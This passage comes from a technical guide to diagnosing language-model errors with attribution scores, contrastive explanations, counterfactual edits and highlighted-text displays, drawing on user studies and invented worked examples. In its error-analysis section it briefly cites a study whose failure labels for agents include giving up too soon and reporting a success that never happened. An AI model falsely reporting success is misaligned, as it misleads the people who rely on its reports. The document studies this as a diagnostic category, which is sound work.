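| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about one failure in five gave a usable pair of tokens. On every benchmark except EvalPlus, the most common obstacle was finding a foil that met the researchers' conditions. Many failures may not come from a single wrong token, and other problems may be too hard for the model whichever token it writes.

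The scores were often informative when a usable pair existed. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and forbade commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but the scores showed no such effect. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly counted against it. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on a relevant word. Too much weight on an irrelevant word was also frequent in code and in the tasks with tools.

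The researchers could see a likely cause in the prompt scores for most usable cases involving instructions, code and tool use. In mathematics, a large share of cases stayed unexplained even after they traced the contributions from layer to layer. In one case, the model was continuing a decimal that began with 1.4 and chose the digit 0 over 1. The cause is probably how the model computed a power, which no word in the prompt shows.

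People who knew the answer was wrong had to judge how much weight a word deserved before they could say it had "too little". A second finding depends less on such judgement. Masking the highest-scoring prompt tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token. Masking has the same weaknesses as deletion, described in the previous section, so rewording the instruction is a better test of the cause. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers had switched reasoning off on three of the benchmarks.

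### Outputs that share tokens or differ throughout

If the target and the foil begin with the same token, the logit difference at that position is zero and cannot explain the choice. Suppose the target is "cabinet", which the model splits into "cab" and "inet", and the foil is "cabin", which it splits into "cab" and "in". The practitioner adds "cab" to the end of the prompt and contrasts "inet" with "in". The same method works for whole sentences. "Refunds take five working days" and "Refunds take ten working days" first differ at the third word, so the practitioner contrasts "five" with "ten" after "Refunds take".

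After the first difference, the two texts give the model different contexts, and comparing them token by token no longer makes sense. For a whole phrase or sentence, the practitioner can contrast total log-probabilities instead:

$$D(x) = \sum_{i} \ln P(t_i \mid t_{<i}, x) - \sum_{i} \ln P(f_i \mid f_{<i}, x)$$

Here t and f are the two complete texts, and any opening they share cancels. Suppose a prompt contains an outdated refund policy as well as the current one, and the model writes "five working days" when the right answer is "two weeks". With invented numbers, deleting the outdated policy has this effect:

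| Prompt | P("five working days") | P("two weeks") | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.38 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| Without the outdated policy | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.79 |

The outdated policy scores 2.25 − (−1.79) = 4.04. Longer texts usually have lower probabilities, but this affects D both before and after the deletion, so much of the effect cancels in the score.

A correct answer can also have several wordings, such as "two weeks" and "fourteen days". The practitioner can add up the probabilities of the wordings for each of the two answers being compared before taking logarithms. Leaving out a wording may wrongly suggest that a passage steers the model away from the right answer when it only steers the model away from one way of phrasing it.

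Gu and colleagues handle long answers in another way, which suits code because the exact correct text is often known. They feed the model the reference answer and compare the correct token with its strongest competitor at every position. This finds every place where the model would go wrong even after a correct beginning. They then use these contrasts to choose which neurons to change. On tasks with outdated library functions, this repair raised the average share of programs that passed their tests from 20.1% to 66.7%. However, explaining a failure does not necessarily show how to repair it. The neurons that attribution identified as responsible for a failure were mostly different from those best suited to correcting it, with an overlap of only 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 would mean identical sets.

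None of these calculations handles errors that build up over many reasoning steps. Tan and colleagues leave contrasts between phrases or whole steps to future work.

### Highlighting the differences between two texts

Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, contrast two input texts, such as a sentence and its translation, instead of two possible outputs. They start with a model that scores how closely a translation matches the original. An alignment program pairs corresponding phrases as candidates for deletion, and phrases without a counterpart can also be candidates. The method deletes one candidate at a time and highlights the one whose removal most improves the score, with a bonus for short phrases. It then repeats the search on the remaining text until the model judges the texts equivalent or no deletion helps.

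On 418 pairs of English and French sentences with small differences in meaning, the highlights matched human markings much better than those from two older methods, LIME and SHAP. The F1 score combines the share of highlighted words that people had also marked with the share of human-marked words that the method highlighted. On the English side, it was 62 for this method, 41 for both LIME and SHAP, and 43 for random highlighting.

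Briakou and colleagues then tested whether the highlights helped bilingual people find differences. In the first study, 12 people per language pair checked translations between English and French or English and Spanish. Some translations contained small edits, such as "a senior role" for "the title of executive producer". People who saw highlights were more accurate in both languages, although the researchers used a lenient significance level of 0.1. They also agreed with each other more. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for Spanish.

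The second study used English translations of Portuguese texts, some with serious errors. Some of these errors reversed the meaning by changing a word or two, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". Highlights helped people catch a significantly larger share of these reversals. They made no significant difference for more obvious errors, such as invented phrases, which people mostly noticed anyway but sometimes rated as minor. Highlights also didn't significantly change the share of reported errors that were real.

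Participants rated the usefulness of the highlights between 3.8 and 4.2 out of 5, but complained of false alarms and missed differences. One worried about overlooking errors in the unmarked text, which is also a risk with shaded uncertainty scores. Both studies compared contrastive highlights with no highlights, so they show that the tool helped but don't show whether it helped more than ordinary highlighting of single words would have.

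Unlike most explanations of model outputs, these highlights were easy to check. They pointed to two phrases that the reader could compare in a few seconds without an outside source.

### Counterfactual edits

A contrastive score divides the credit for a choice among the words of the existing prompt. In the agreement error, "cabinet" has a score of 1.99 in favour of "is". A counterfactual edit changes the prompt so that the model produces the foil. Here, it might replace "cabinet" with "cabinets", after which the model writes "are".

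Anyone can test an edit by running the model, even through an API that returns only text. But an edit shows only one change that is enough to alter the output, and there may be many others. Replacing "keys to" with "keys for" might also produce "are", and then it would be wrong to conclude that the number of the nearest noun was the only cause of the model's error.

To repair the prompt, the edit must also leave the right answer unchanged. Replacing "keys" with "key" makes "is" correct, so it tests whether the model responds to the subject at all but reveals little about how to repair the original prompt. In the refund example, deleting the outdated policy repairs the prompt, while rewriting the current policy to say "five working days" only hides the error by changing the right answer.

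Finding a small edit that changes the output can take many runs of the model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens to delete, even without considering replacements. Yin and Neubig used gradients partly because such searches become impractical with long prompts and many possible foils. The two techniques work well together. A practitioner can use contrastive scores to pick out a few words, then try natural replacements for only those words.

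Briakou and colleagues list several ways researchers generate edits automatically, including specially trained editing models and prompts to a language model. A practitioner can likewise ask the model that made the mistake which change to the prompt would have led to the right answer. The reply is only a suggestion, so the practitioner needs to test it by sending the edited prompt in a new conversation, several times if the product samples its answers, and counting how often the foil appears. The conversation needs to be new because the model could otherwise copy the right answer from the discussion of the mistake.

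## Turning scores into highlighted text that people can read

Turning an attribution score into a coloured word involves several choices, each of which can change what a reader concludes. These choices matter for the erasure scores for "is", the wrong verb after "The keys to the cabinet". "Cabinet" scored 1.50, "keys" −0.44 and the first "The" 0.41.

### One result, three impressions

Suppose a display uses red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, with stronger colours for larger scores. Here are three ways to draw the same result:

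| Word | Score | Scaled by the largest value | Scaled, negative scores hidden | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cabinet | 1.50 | 1.00, strong red | Strong red | Strong red |
| keys | −0.44 | −0.29, pale blue | No colour | No colour |
| The | 0.41 | 0.27, pale red | Pale red | No colour |

In the first version, "cabinet" counts strongly towards "is" and "keys" counts weakly against it. With negative scores hidden, "The" seems to matter more than "keys", and a reader could reasonably conclude that the model did not use the subject of the sentence. With the threshold, "cabinet" alone seems to explain the error. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 would highlight "keys" again but not "The", although their scores are almost the same size.

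The first version is best for investigating an error because it keeps the word that should have determined the verb. Contrastive scores are less sensitive to these choices. The scores measured against "are" were 1.99 for "cabinet", −1.65 for "keys" and 0.01 for "The", so any absolute-value threshold between 0.01 and 1.65 keeps the two relevant words and drops the irrelevant one.

### Merging tokens into words and sentences

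Readers expect one colour per word, so the software has to combine the scores of a word's tokens. For token probabilities, Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the tokens' log-probabilities, converted the average back to a probability, and displayed 1 minus that probability as the word's uncertainty. With the earlier probabilities for "cab" and "inet", this method gives "cabinet" an uncertainty of 46%, well below the 70% chance that the model would have written something else.

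A word's attribution score is usually the sum of its tokens' scores. *DePass* (2025), which describes another attribution method, notes that a word's importance may be spread over its tokens, so showing only the highest-scoring token can understate it. The scores have to keep their signs until they are added. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead takes the absolute value of each token's score before combining them. If "cab" scored 0.9 and "inet" −0.7, the total for "cabinet" would be 0.2 with signs and 1.6 without them.

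Highlighting long prompts requires units larger than single tokens. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that adds up token scores over words, sentences, lines or paragraphs and rescales the colours to match. Adding favours long units, since thirty words scoring 0.05 each total 1.50, the same as "cabinet" alone. Averaging avoids this but can hide a decisive word, because a thirty-word sentence in which one word scores 1.50 and the rest score 0 averages only 0.05.

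A long sentence fills more of the screen with colour than a short one with the same score. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that this can make long segments look more important than they are. They found it a minor problem in their own examples, but didn't test it on users. The tool can also show each token in its own box, which is more precise but harder to read.

### Dropping punctuation and common words

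Villavicencio and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting symbols before colouring the text. That is reasonable for uncertainty, since few readers care about the uncertainty of a comma prediction. But in an attribution display, removing these symbols can hide a failure of the attribution method.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) sampled 50 cases from each of four datasets in which a model copied the right answer from its context but none of the five highest-scoring tokens matched that answer. In the two datasets with short contexts, about a third of these cases had their top scores on punctuation, common words or boilerplate such as "Fact:". If the software had dropped those tokens and rescaled the remaining scores, the reader would have seen a clear highlight on some other word and no sign that the scoring had failed.

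A safer display shows the dropped tokens in grey and states their share of the sum of absolute scores. If that share is large, the practitioner should test the method before interpreting the colours.

*Usable XAI* (2024) recommends normalising scores before adding them up over a whole answer. Scores for different output words are not directly comparable, and those for function words such as "the" and "is" are often disproportionately large.

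### Scale, sign and colour

Scaling by the largest value within one text always makes at least one word dark, however small the effects are. Scores of 0.150, −0.044 and 0.041 would look exactly like the cabinet result, although every effect is a tenth of the size. A fixed scale across texts avoids this, but one extreme score can make all the others look pale. If another prompt in the log has a word with a score of 6.00, "cabinet" drops to a quarter of full strength and "keys" to 7%, which is hard to distinguish from white. Scaling within the text works well for examining one error. A fixed scale works well for comparing errors, especially if every score above, say, the 95th percentile gets the same full colour.

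Signed scores need two colours that meet at zero. Some plotting software instead stretches the colour scale from the lowest score to the highest and puts white in the middle. For the cabinet scores, the middle is 0.53, so "The", at 0.41, would turn pale blue although its score is positive. Red and green are a poor pair because many colour-blind readers can't tell them apart. The legend should name the outputs, for example "towards 'is'" and "against 'is'", because readers could take "positive" to mean good.

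Probabilities always run from 0 to 1, but tools colour that range differently. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing models, uses five colour tiers, with orange from 0.2 up to 0.4 and red below 0.2. In "Refunds take five working days", the word "five" had a probability of 0.40, which puts it just above the orange tier. At 0.39 it would be orange. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) uses a continuous scale to compare the answers of two models. Tokens above roughly 0.7 have no colour, and below that the background goes from pale yellow through orange to deep red as the probability falls. On this scale, 0.39 and 0.40 look almost the same. Tiers are easier to explain in a legend, but they give nearly equal probabilities different colours when a tier boundary falls between them.

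The direction of the scale can also cause confusion. In *LogitScope* (2026), users choose which measure to display, and stronger colour means a higher value, so strong colour marks high uncertainty in the entropy view but low uncertainty in the probability view. Displaying 1 minus the probability would make strong colour mark high uncertainty in both.

### Thresholds and numbers on demand

A threshold that sounds strict may still colour a lot of text. When Berry compared answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to the same prompt, 174 tokens, about a quarter of the two answers, had a probability below 70%. If too much text is coloured, people can start to ignore the highlighting. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) marked low-confidence words in speech transcripts at two thresholds. Neither clearly changed how many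 errors people corrected. Of the 16 participants who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while.

Letting readers adjust the threshold or colour intensity helps them explore the scores. But two people can then see different highlighting for the same result, so a saved screenshot should include the settings.

Exact numbers are easier to compare than shades, but they clutter the text. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) tested ways of showing uncertainty on objects in augmented reality. Percentages and size worked best overall, but some people preferred colour because it covered less of the scene, and one called the percentages "easy to understand but distracting". Text displays usually compromise by colouring the words and showing a word's number in a pop-up when the reader hovers over or clicks on it. The study supports this only indirectly,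 because it tested objects in a scene rather than words in a sentence. For an attribution score, the pop-up should give the measurement behind it, such as "Without this word, the probability of 'is' falls from 0.45 to 0.10", because few readers know what a score of 1.50 means.

### Word length and other distractions

Even when the colours are right, readers don't judge a word's importance by colour alone. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 English review sentences each. They told participants that a model was judging whether the reviews were positive or negative, and that red shading showed how important each word was to the model. Participants rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it had been to the model. The shading was random, so long words were no more likely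 to be dark than short ones.

The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Several other properties also had significant effects:

- **Word length:** ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- **Sentence length:** words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Emotional tone:** strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings. Participants seem to have mixed in their own view of which words matter in a review.
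- **Rank:** a word got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own colour was the same.
- **Order:** ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

A second study, with 25 participants, used German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. It confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order, but not of rank. It also found effects of capital letters, position in the sentence and grammatical role.

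In a third study, 60 people saw real scores from integrated gradients in three formats, with 50 sentences in each. One was ordinary shading. Another was corrected shading, where the researchers used the first study's data to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate, then made those words lighter or darker. The third placed a bar for each word in a separate strip, so every word had the same drawing area and a visible maximum.

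The bars removed the effect of word length. The corrected shading removed the effect of order but replaced the word-length bias with a different one that was just as strong. Neither format removed most of the other effects, including rank, which the researchers had expected the bars to reduce. Bars are therefore a good choice when the text is short and comparing words matters. They take up a lot of room in a long prompt, so shading that shows numbers on request is more practical there.

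### Neighbouring words

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same task to test whether a word's colour changes how important its neighbour seems, as with "New" and "York". Participants rated the importance of one word in each of 150 Wikipedia sentences, with highlighting that supposedly came from a fact-checking model. After attention checks, the researchers analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. The word-length effect appeared again in both groups.

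When the scores were random, people rated a moderately dark word closer to the colour of its left neighbour if the two belonged to the same phrase. For example, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a darker one. The table shows the p-value for each kind of neighbour, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if that neighbour had no effect.

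| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | 0.038 | 0.49 |
| Left, unrelated | 0.002 | 0.37 |
| Right, same phrase | 0.578 | 0.01 |
| Right, unrelated | 0.049 | 0.06 |

No kind of neighbour had a significant effect in both experiments. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this is because the SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other, while random scores don't. The smaller second group may also have contributed. The results support the general claim that neighbours matter, but are too inconsistent for a designer to correct the colours in advance. Giving a fixed phrase such as "New York" one combined score and one colour avoids the problem within the phrase, but not between the phrase and the words around it.

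Both papers measured crowdworkers' ratings, and neither tested whether the biases led anyone to make a wrong decision. Practitioners who know the system may be less affected, or may have stronger opinions about which words should matter.

### Common misreadings

Readers can mistake highlighting for a sign that an answer is correct. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them, and an interface coloured both. The colour meant only that the model had linked a statement to the question. With highlights, people with limited time checked answers in 47 seconds instead of 62 and were better at recognising right answers. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to persuade them that it was right. With uncertainty shading, readers can make the same mistake by trusting whatever has no colour. Labels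 such as "used from your question" or "low model probability" are clearer than "verified" or "risky", which wrongly imply that someone has checked the text.

Highlighting shows which words influenced a model's output, but not why. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) used a classifier that had learned to treat the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. In a lab study, all eight participants were confused when they saw only the highlighted words. They either made up explanations, which differed from person to person, or gave up on the highlights. When each word came with a description proposed by a language model, such as that fake reviews often mention prominent place names, they reasoned about broader patterns. The descriptions matched real patterns in the reviews, but the paper does not claim that they fully describe how the classifier works.

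In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) found that people clearly preferred written explanations to word highlighting, again in fake-review detection. Each of the 166 participants compared the two for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), the average ratings for six qualities ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. The six ratings overlapped heavily, so they are closer to one general preference than to six separate findings.

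The study did not measure faithfulness, so the preference is little evidence of it. A language model wrote the explanations around cues that people use to judge reviews, so the explanations were likely to seem plausible. One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights", which would be a safer remedy if the note reported what happened when someone removed or replaced the word. Readers could check that result, whereas they could not check a story about the model's reasoning in the same way.

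Practitioners may also need a suggestion about what to do. In *QE4PE* (2025), professional editors corrected machine translations in which errors were highlighted. Highlights made by people brought only limited gains over automatic ones, and the editors did not distinguish between the two in their assessments. The paper suggests combining highlights with proposed edits, since more accurate highlights alone may not help much.

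**Readers can mistake an uncoloured word for one the model ignored.** Some participants in Schuff and colleagues' study treated very pale words as uncoloured, and uncoloured words as unused by the model. One gave a surname the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice" it. In the cabinet example, "keys" has no colour in two of the three versions, although it counted against "is". The duplicate refund passages, which both scored 0 under leave-one-out, would have no colour either. The legend should explain that no colour means "below the threshold", and words without a score should look different, for example with grey text.

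### TokenScope

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) presents an interface that combines coloured text with a way to test alternatives. It is meant mainly for code and works with open decoder-only models. The interface shows the prompt in grey and the model's output in red, orange, dark yellow or black, with black for the tokens the model was most confident about.

When the user clicks on a token, TokenScope shows its probability, rank, surprisal, entropy and margin (the gap between the most probable token and the second most probable). It also lists alternative tokens, five by default. The user can choose one or type something else, and the model continues from there. TokenScope keeps every version in a tree. In one example, a small Qwen model writes a sorting function, and the user replaces "return" with "print" to see how the code would have continued.

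In the cabinet example, a practitioner could click on "is", see "are" at 0.40, select it and check whether the rest of the text improves. This shows whether the wrong token affected the later text, but not which words in the prompt led the model to choose it. TokenScope also displays attention weights, but they shouldn't be used to identify those words because of the weaknesses described earlier.

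For code, TokenScope can combine token scores into expressions, statements, lines or blocks. If a token overlaps several code elements, the tool assigns it to the one with the highest priority, such as a variable name over a bracket. This feature works only for Python and may fail on incomplete code. TokenScope also needs token probabilities and attention weights, which rules out most closed models, and it runs more slowly than software built for live products.

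Esmaeili and Fard report no user study, so there is no evidence yet that TokenScope helps people find errors faster or more reliably. The colours alone may not help, since programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues did no better with low-probability tokens highlighted than with no highlights. Replacing a token and watching the result is more promising because it tests a specific idea about the mistake, but it still needs to be tested with programmers.

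### A short test of a display

A team can check in about 15 minutes per person whether people read its display correctly. The participants should be future users who had no part in designing it.

1. Prepare six short texts with scores chosen by the team. Include a short and a long word with equal scores, a word with a negative score, a word just below the threshold, and a wrong answer that the display makes look reassuring.
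2. Show each text with its legend, and ask what the colours mean before explaining anything.
3. Ask questions with known answers. For the cabinet example, these could be "Which word did most to produce 'is'?", "Did 'keys' make 'is' more or less likely?" and "Did the model use the words without colour?" The right answer to the last one is that the display doesn't show this.
4. Ask whether the model's output is correct and how the colours affected that judgement. Anyone who treats the colours as proof has misread them.
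5. Show one text again with the scores of two words swapped. If people still name the same word as most important, they are judging the text and not the colours.
6. Change the display wherever people go wrong, and repeat the test with new participants. Rewording the legend is the cheapest change, but if people misread a colour with the legend in front of them, the colour itself has to change.

Testing with ten readers is enough to find the common problems. If one reader in five makes a particular mistake, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will make it, compared with 67% for a group of five.

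## Using explanations in error analysis

An explanation covers only one output. To prevent errors in a product, a practitioner also needs to know how often an error occurs, what the cases have in common, and whether a change removes it without causing new errors. Error analysis is how practitioners find this out, and the three techniques can help with parts of it.

### The procedure

Suppose a company's assistant sometimes tells customers the wrong refund period.

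1. Define correct output. Here an answer might count as correct if it gives the period in the current policy and no other. The three techniques can't supply this definition, but a contrastive explanation depends on it, because the correct answer is the natural foil.
2. Run a baseline. Send a fixed set of real questions through the product with its normal settings and save every output. If the product samples its answers, run each question several times. Uncertainty estimates show which of the right answers were close calls.
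3. Collect failures by marking the outputs right or wrong. Uncertainty scores can put likely errors at the top of the pile.
4. Group the failures by what went wrong, and count each group. Attribution scores can split a group whose members look alike but have different causes.
5. Form a hypothesis about the largest or most harmful group. Feature importance suggests words or passages to investigate, and contrastive scores narrow these down to the ones that favoured the wrong output over the right one.
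6. Change one thing, such as one instruction or one retrieved document. After two changes at once, nobody can tell which of them worked. The contrastive score D can reveal a shift in the odds even when the text stays the same.
7. Rerun the product on held-out cases, meaning cases that nobody looked at while choosing the change. The outputs show directly whether it worked, so explanations add little at this step. Any cut-off for uncertainty needs checking again.

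### Collecting and grouping failures

Reviewing the least confident answers first finds errors faster but makes the sample unrepresentative. In the invented calibration table used earlier, the error rate is 40% among the 300 least confident answers and 26% among all 1,000.

The practitioner can correct this by also reading some of the other 700 answers and weighting the results. Suppose they read 100 answers from each part and find 40 errors among the doubtful answers and 20 among the rest. The raw error rate is 30%, which is too high because doubtful answers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the full set. Weighting each part by its real share gives 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 26%.

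Error analysis should start from what a reader can see in the output. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* describes this step for agents that investigate faults in computer systems. The researchers used a fixed list of failure types to label 310 records of agents' work, covering three models. The types include giving up too soon and reporting a success that never happened. Two people can label the same record and compare their answers, although the labels don't explain why the agent failed.

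Attribution is useful when the same error may have several causes. Suppose 30 answers give the wrong refund period. In 18 of them, an outdated policy has the highest contrastive score, and in the other 12, no passage has much influence. The outdated policy in the document store probably caused the 18 errors. In the other 12, the search may have failed to retrieve the current policy, and the model may have relied on its training instead. Deleting the outdated policy and rerunning the 18 cases would check this split, which is otherwise based only on the scores.

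### Why one explained output is not enough

Suppose a practitioner draws n failures at random and finds the same pattern in all of them. With 95% confidence, the pattern occurs in at least this share of all failures:

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If every failure in a random sample shows the same pattern, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the pattern's share of all failures is 5% for a sample of one, 74% for ten and 90% for thirty. A pattern found in one explained failure could therefore be absent from nineteen failures out of twenty. The evidence is weaker still in practice, because people seldom choose failures at random. They pick the one a customer complained about or the one with the clearest heat map.

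The pattern may also be just as common when the model is right. In "The key to the cabinet is", the verb is correct, and the nearest noun, "cabinet", also favours "is". If the nearest noun scores highly here too, the high score describes how the model handles such sentences in general, not just its errors. Explaining a sample of correct outputs alongside the wrong ones helps to check for this.

An explanation also doesn't determine how to repair the error. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) reports a survey of 31 people in which the action each person proposed depended heavily on what they thought had caused the model's error. For example, those who suspected mislabelled data wanted to fix the labelling process, while others wanted to inspect the features or collect more data. A high score for "cabinet" is compatible with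 several of these beliefs. Even when the cause is clear, the best place to intervene may be elsewhere, as Gu and colleagues found with neurons.

### Matched sentences for the cabinet error

The contrastive scores for "The keys to the cabinet" were 1.99 for "cabinet" and −1.65 for "keys". They suggest the hypothesis that the model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. To test it, the practitioner writes four versions of the sentence that differ only in whether each noun is singular or plural. The probabilities below are invented, and D is again the logarithm of p("is") / p("are").

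| Sentence so far | p("is") | p("are") | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0.12 | 0.60 | −1.61 |
| The key to the cabinet | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.00 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The nearest noun affects D, but the subject affects it more. Changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" raises D by 1.73 after "keys" and by 2.30 after "key", an average of 2.01, while changing "keys" to "key" raises it by 2.59 on average. The erasure scores ranked the two nouns in the opposite order, but deleting a noun changes more than whether it is singular or plural.

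The last row contradicts the hypothesis as stated. If the model made the verb agree with the nearest noun, it would assign "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The key to the cabinets", but it assigns "is" twice the probability of "are".

The model also has a general bias toward "is". Each noun is singular in two versions and plural in two, so a model with no bias toward either verb should have an average D of about 0. The average here is 0.55. Subtracting this from the original sentence's D of 0.12 gives −0.43, which would make "are" more probable. In this example, the error occurs only with both the effect of "cabinet" and the bias toward "is".

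The result from one set of four sentences might be specific to the nouns "key" and "cabinet", so the practitioner repeats the test with 50 pairs of nouns and counts how often the model gives the wrong verb a higher probability than the correct one.

| Subject | Nearest noun | Wrong verb preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | Singular | 19 of 50 |
| Singular | Plural | 6 of 50 |
| Plural | Plural | 1 of 50 |
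| Singular | Singular | 0 of 50 |

A model that relied only on the nearest noun would fail on nearly all the sentences in the top two rows. A model with only a bias toward "is" would fail about equally often on both kinds of plural subject. The invented results fit a combination of the two accounts, but neither one alone.

The test also measures how often the error occurs, which the scores could not do. The error rate for a plural subject followed by a singular noun is 38%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. To estimate how often customers see the error, the practitioner has to count such sentences in the product's output. If they make up 3% of it, about 1.1% of all sentences contain the error.

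The test takes 200 short requests. If log-probabilities aren't available, the practitioner can ask the model to complete each sentence and read the verb. Each pair of nouns has to make sense in all four versions. Using each noun as the subject in one set and as the nearest noun in another helps keep a quirk in how the model handles one word from distorting the totals.

### Testing a repair

Suppose the team tries two changes to the prompt. One adds an instruction to make each verb agree with its subject, and the other adds a sample sentence, "The boxes on the shelf are empty". The team tests both on new nouns, with 100 sentences of each type. The table shows how many verbs were wrong, using invented numbers.

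| Subject and nearest noun | Original prompt | With the instruction | With the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular | 36 | 22 | 11 |
| Singular, plural | 13 | 10 | 31 |
| Plural, plural | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Singular, singular | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 51 | 34 | 47 |

A team that tested only sentences like the one in the complaint would choose the sample sentence, which cuts those errors by more than two thirds. The other rows show that it works by making the model write "are" more often everywhere. The instruction fixes fewer errors of the kind in the complaint but causes no visible harm elsewhere. The totals count all four types equally, but the team should weight them by how often each type occurs in its product.

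Because each prompt was tested on the same sentences, the team can also compare the results sentence by sentence. Suppose the instruction corrected 17 of the 36 errors in the top row and introduced 3 new ones. If the instruction had no effect, corrections and new errors should be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would occur about 3 times in 1,000. With 6 corrections and 1 new error, the ratio would be similar but the evidence would be weak, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

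The verb is still wrong in 22 of the 100 sentences. The practitioner can go back to step 5 with those sentences or try a different kind of repair, such as a separate proofreading request.

### Eight practitioners with a diagnostic toolkit

In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) watched practitioners attempt error analysis with attribution methods available. The thesis uses terms from medicine. A symptom is a problem anyone can see in the output, such as an ignored instruction or a vague answer. A sign can only be found by testing, such as an answer that changes after a harmless rewording, or attribution scores that fall on irrelevant words. A failure pattern is a recurring combination of symptoms and signs that suggests an explanation, such as reliance on a shortcut.

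In these terms, the wrong verb is a symptom, the high score for "cabinet" is a sign, and the tendency to match the verb to the nearest noun is a failure pattern. Beekman treats failure patterns as hypotheses and avoids fixed rules for inferring a cause from a symptom. The framework also separates the knowledge a task requires from the knowledge a model demonstrably uses. This roughly matches the difference between defining correct output and testing a hypothesis.

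The toolkit built on this framework offered 13 tests and methods, including AttnLRP, SHAP and integrated gradients, along with 17 metrics. Users could compare two runs side by side, label runs with symptoms or signs, and export reports. Eight people, including machine-learning engineers, researchers and PhD candidates, tried it between October 2025 and February 2026. They had to check a component of a fictional search system for university students. Four worked on a LongT5 model that summarised scientific papers, and four on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which simplified them. Each had about 30 minutes and no training beyond an optional video.

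Seven of the eight participants began with a baseline run before testing anything specific. All eight read individual outputs, looked at metrics and applied at least one diagnostic method before drawing a conclusion. One participant said that SHAP "helped me get the confirmation that the model was not really working well". Together with the test results and sample outputs, it led this participant to suspect that the model handled meaning poorly, an early hypothesis that was still far from identifying a cause that someone could fix.

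Six of the eight participants needed outside help to interpret a method or metric. They looked up definitions or asked the facilitator or a language model. Definitions weren't enough, because someone can know what a metric measures without knowing what to do about a bad value. The labels for what a model should know and what it really knows confused all eight participants.

No participant completed a cycle of forming a hypothesis, making a change and rerunning the model. Beekman attributes this largely to missing connections between the steps. One participant wanted to change the prompt and rerun only the worst example, which the toolkit didn't allow. Another wanted to correct the data and upload it again, but couldn't see how. Participants also expected to label individual outputs, but the toolkit only let them label whole runs.

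The explanation is plausible, but the short sessions could also account for the result. Thirty minutes is little time to learn an unfamiliar tool and investigate an unfamiliar model, especially when the tool runs one job at a time and some jobs are so slow that people cancel them. The study also had no comparison group working in their usual notebooks, so the results don't show whether the toolkit made anyone faster or more accurate. Beekman designed the toolkit, ran the analysis and recruited participants through the supervisors' contacts, and the thesis discusses the risk of bias.

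The choice of models also limits the findings. Beekman chose them because they ran on the available hardware and made enough mistakes to investigate. A bad summary from a small model is easy to notice, but someone examining a much stronger model might spend most of the half hour looking for an error.

The study is more persuasive as evidence of how people react when they first use these tools. Participants rated the toolkit's overall attractiveness at 1.83 on a scale from −3 to +3, but its clarity at 0.97, below the questionnaire's benchmark average. People can like a diagnostic tool before they understand it. A team that introduces attribution could prepare one worked example from its own product, including the rerun that confirmed or refuted the hypothesis, and let people rerun a single case with one click.

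### Experiments on finding planted bugs

Controlled experiments can measure what Beekman's sessions couldn't, because the researchers introduce the bug themselves and so know the right answer. The clearest ones used image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a set of training images against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had evidently learned the backgrounds. Most of the attribution methods they tested correctly put weight on the background.

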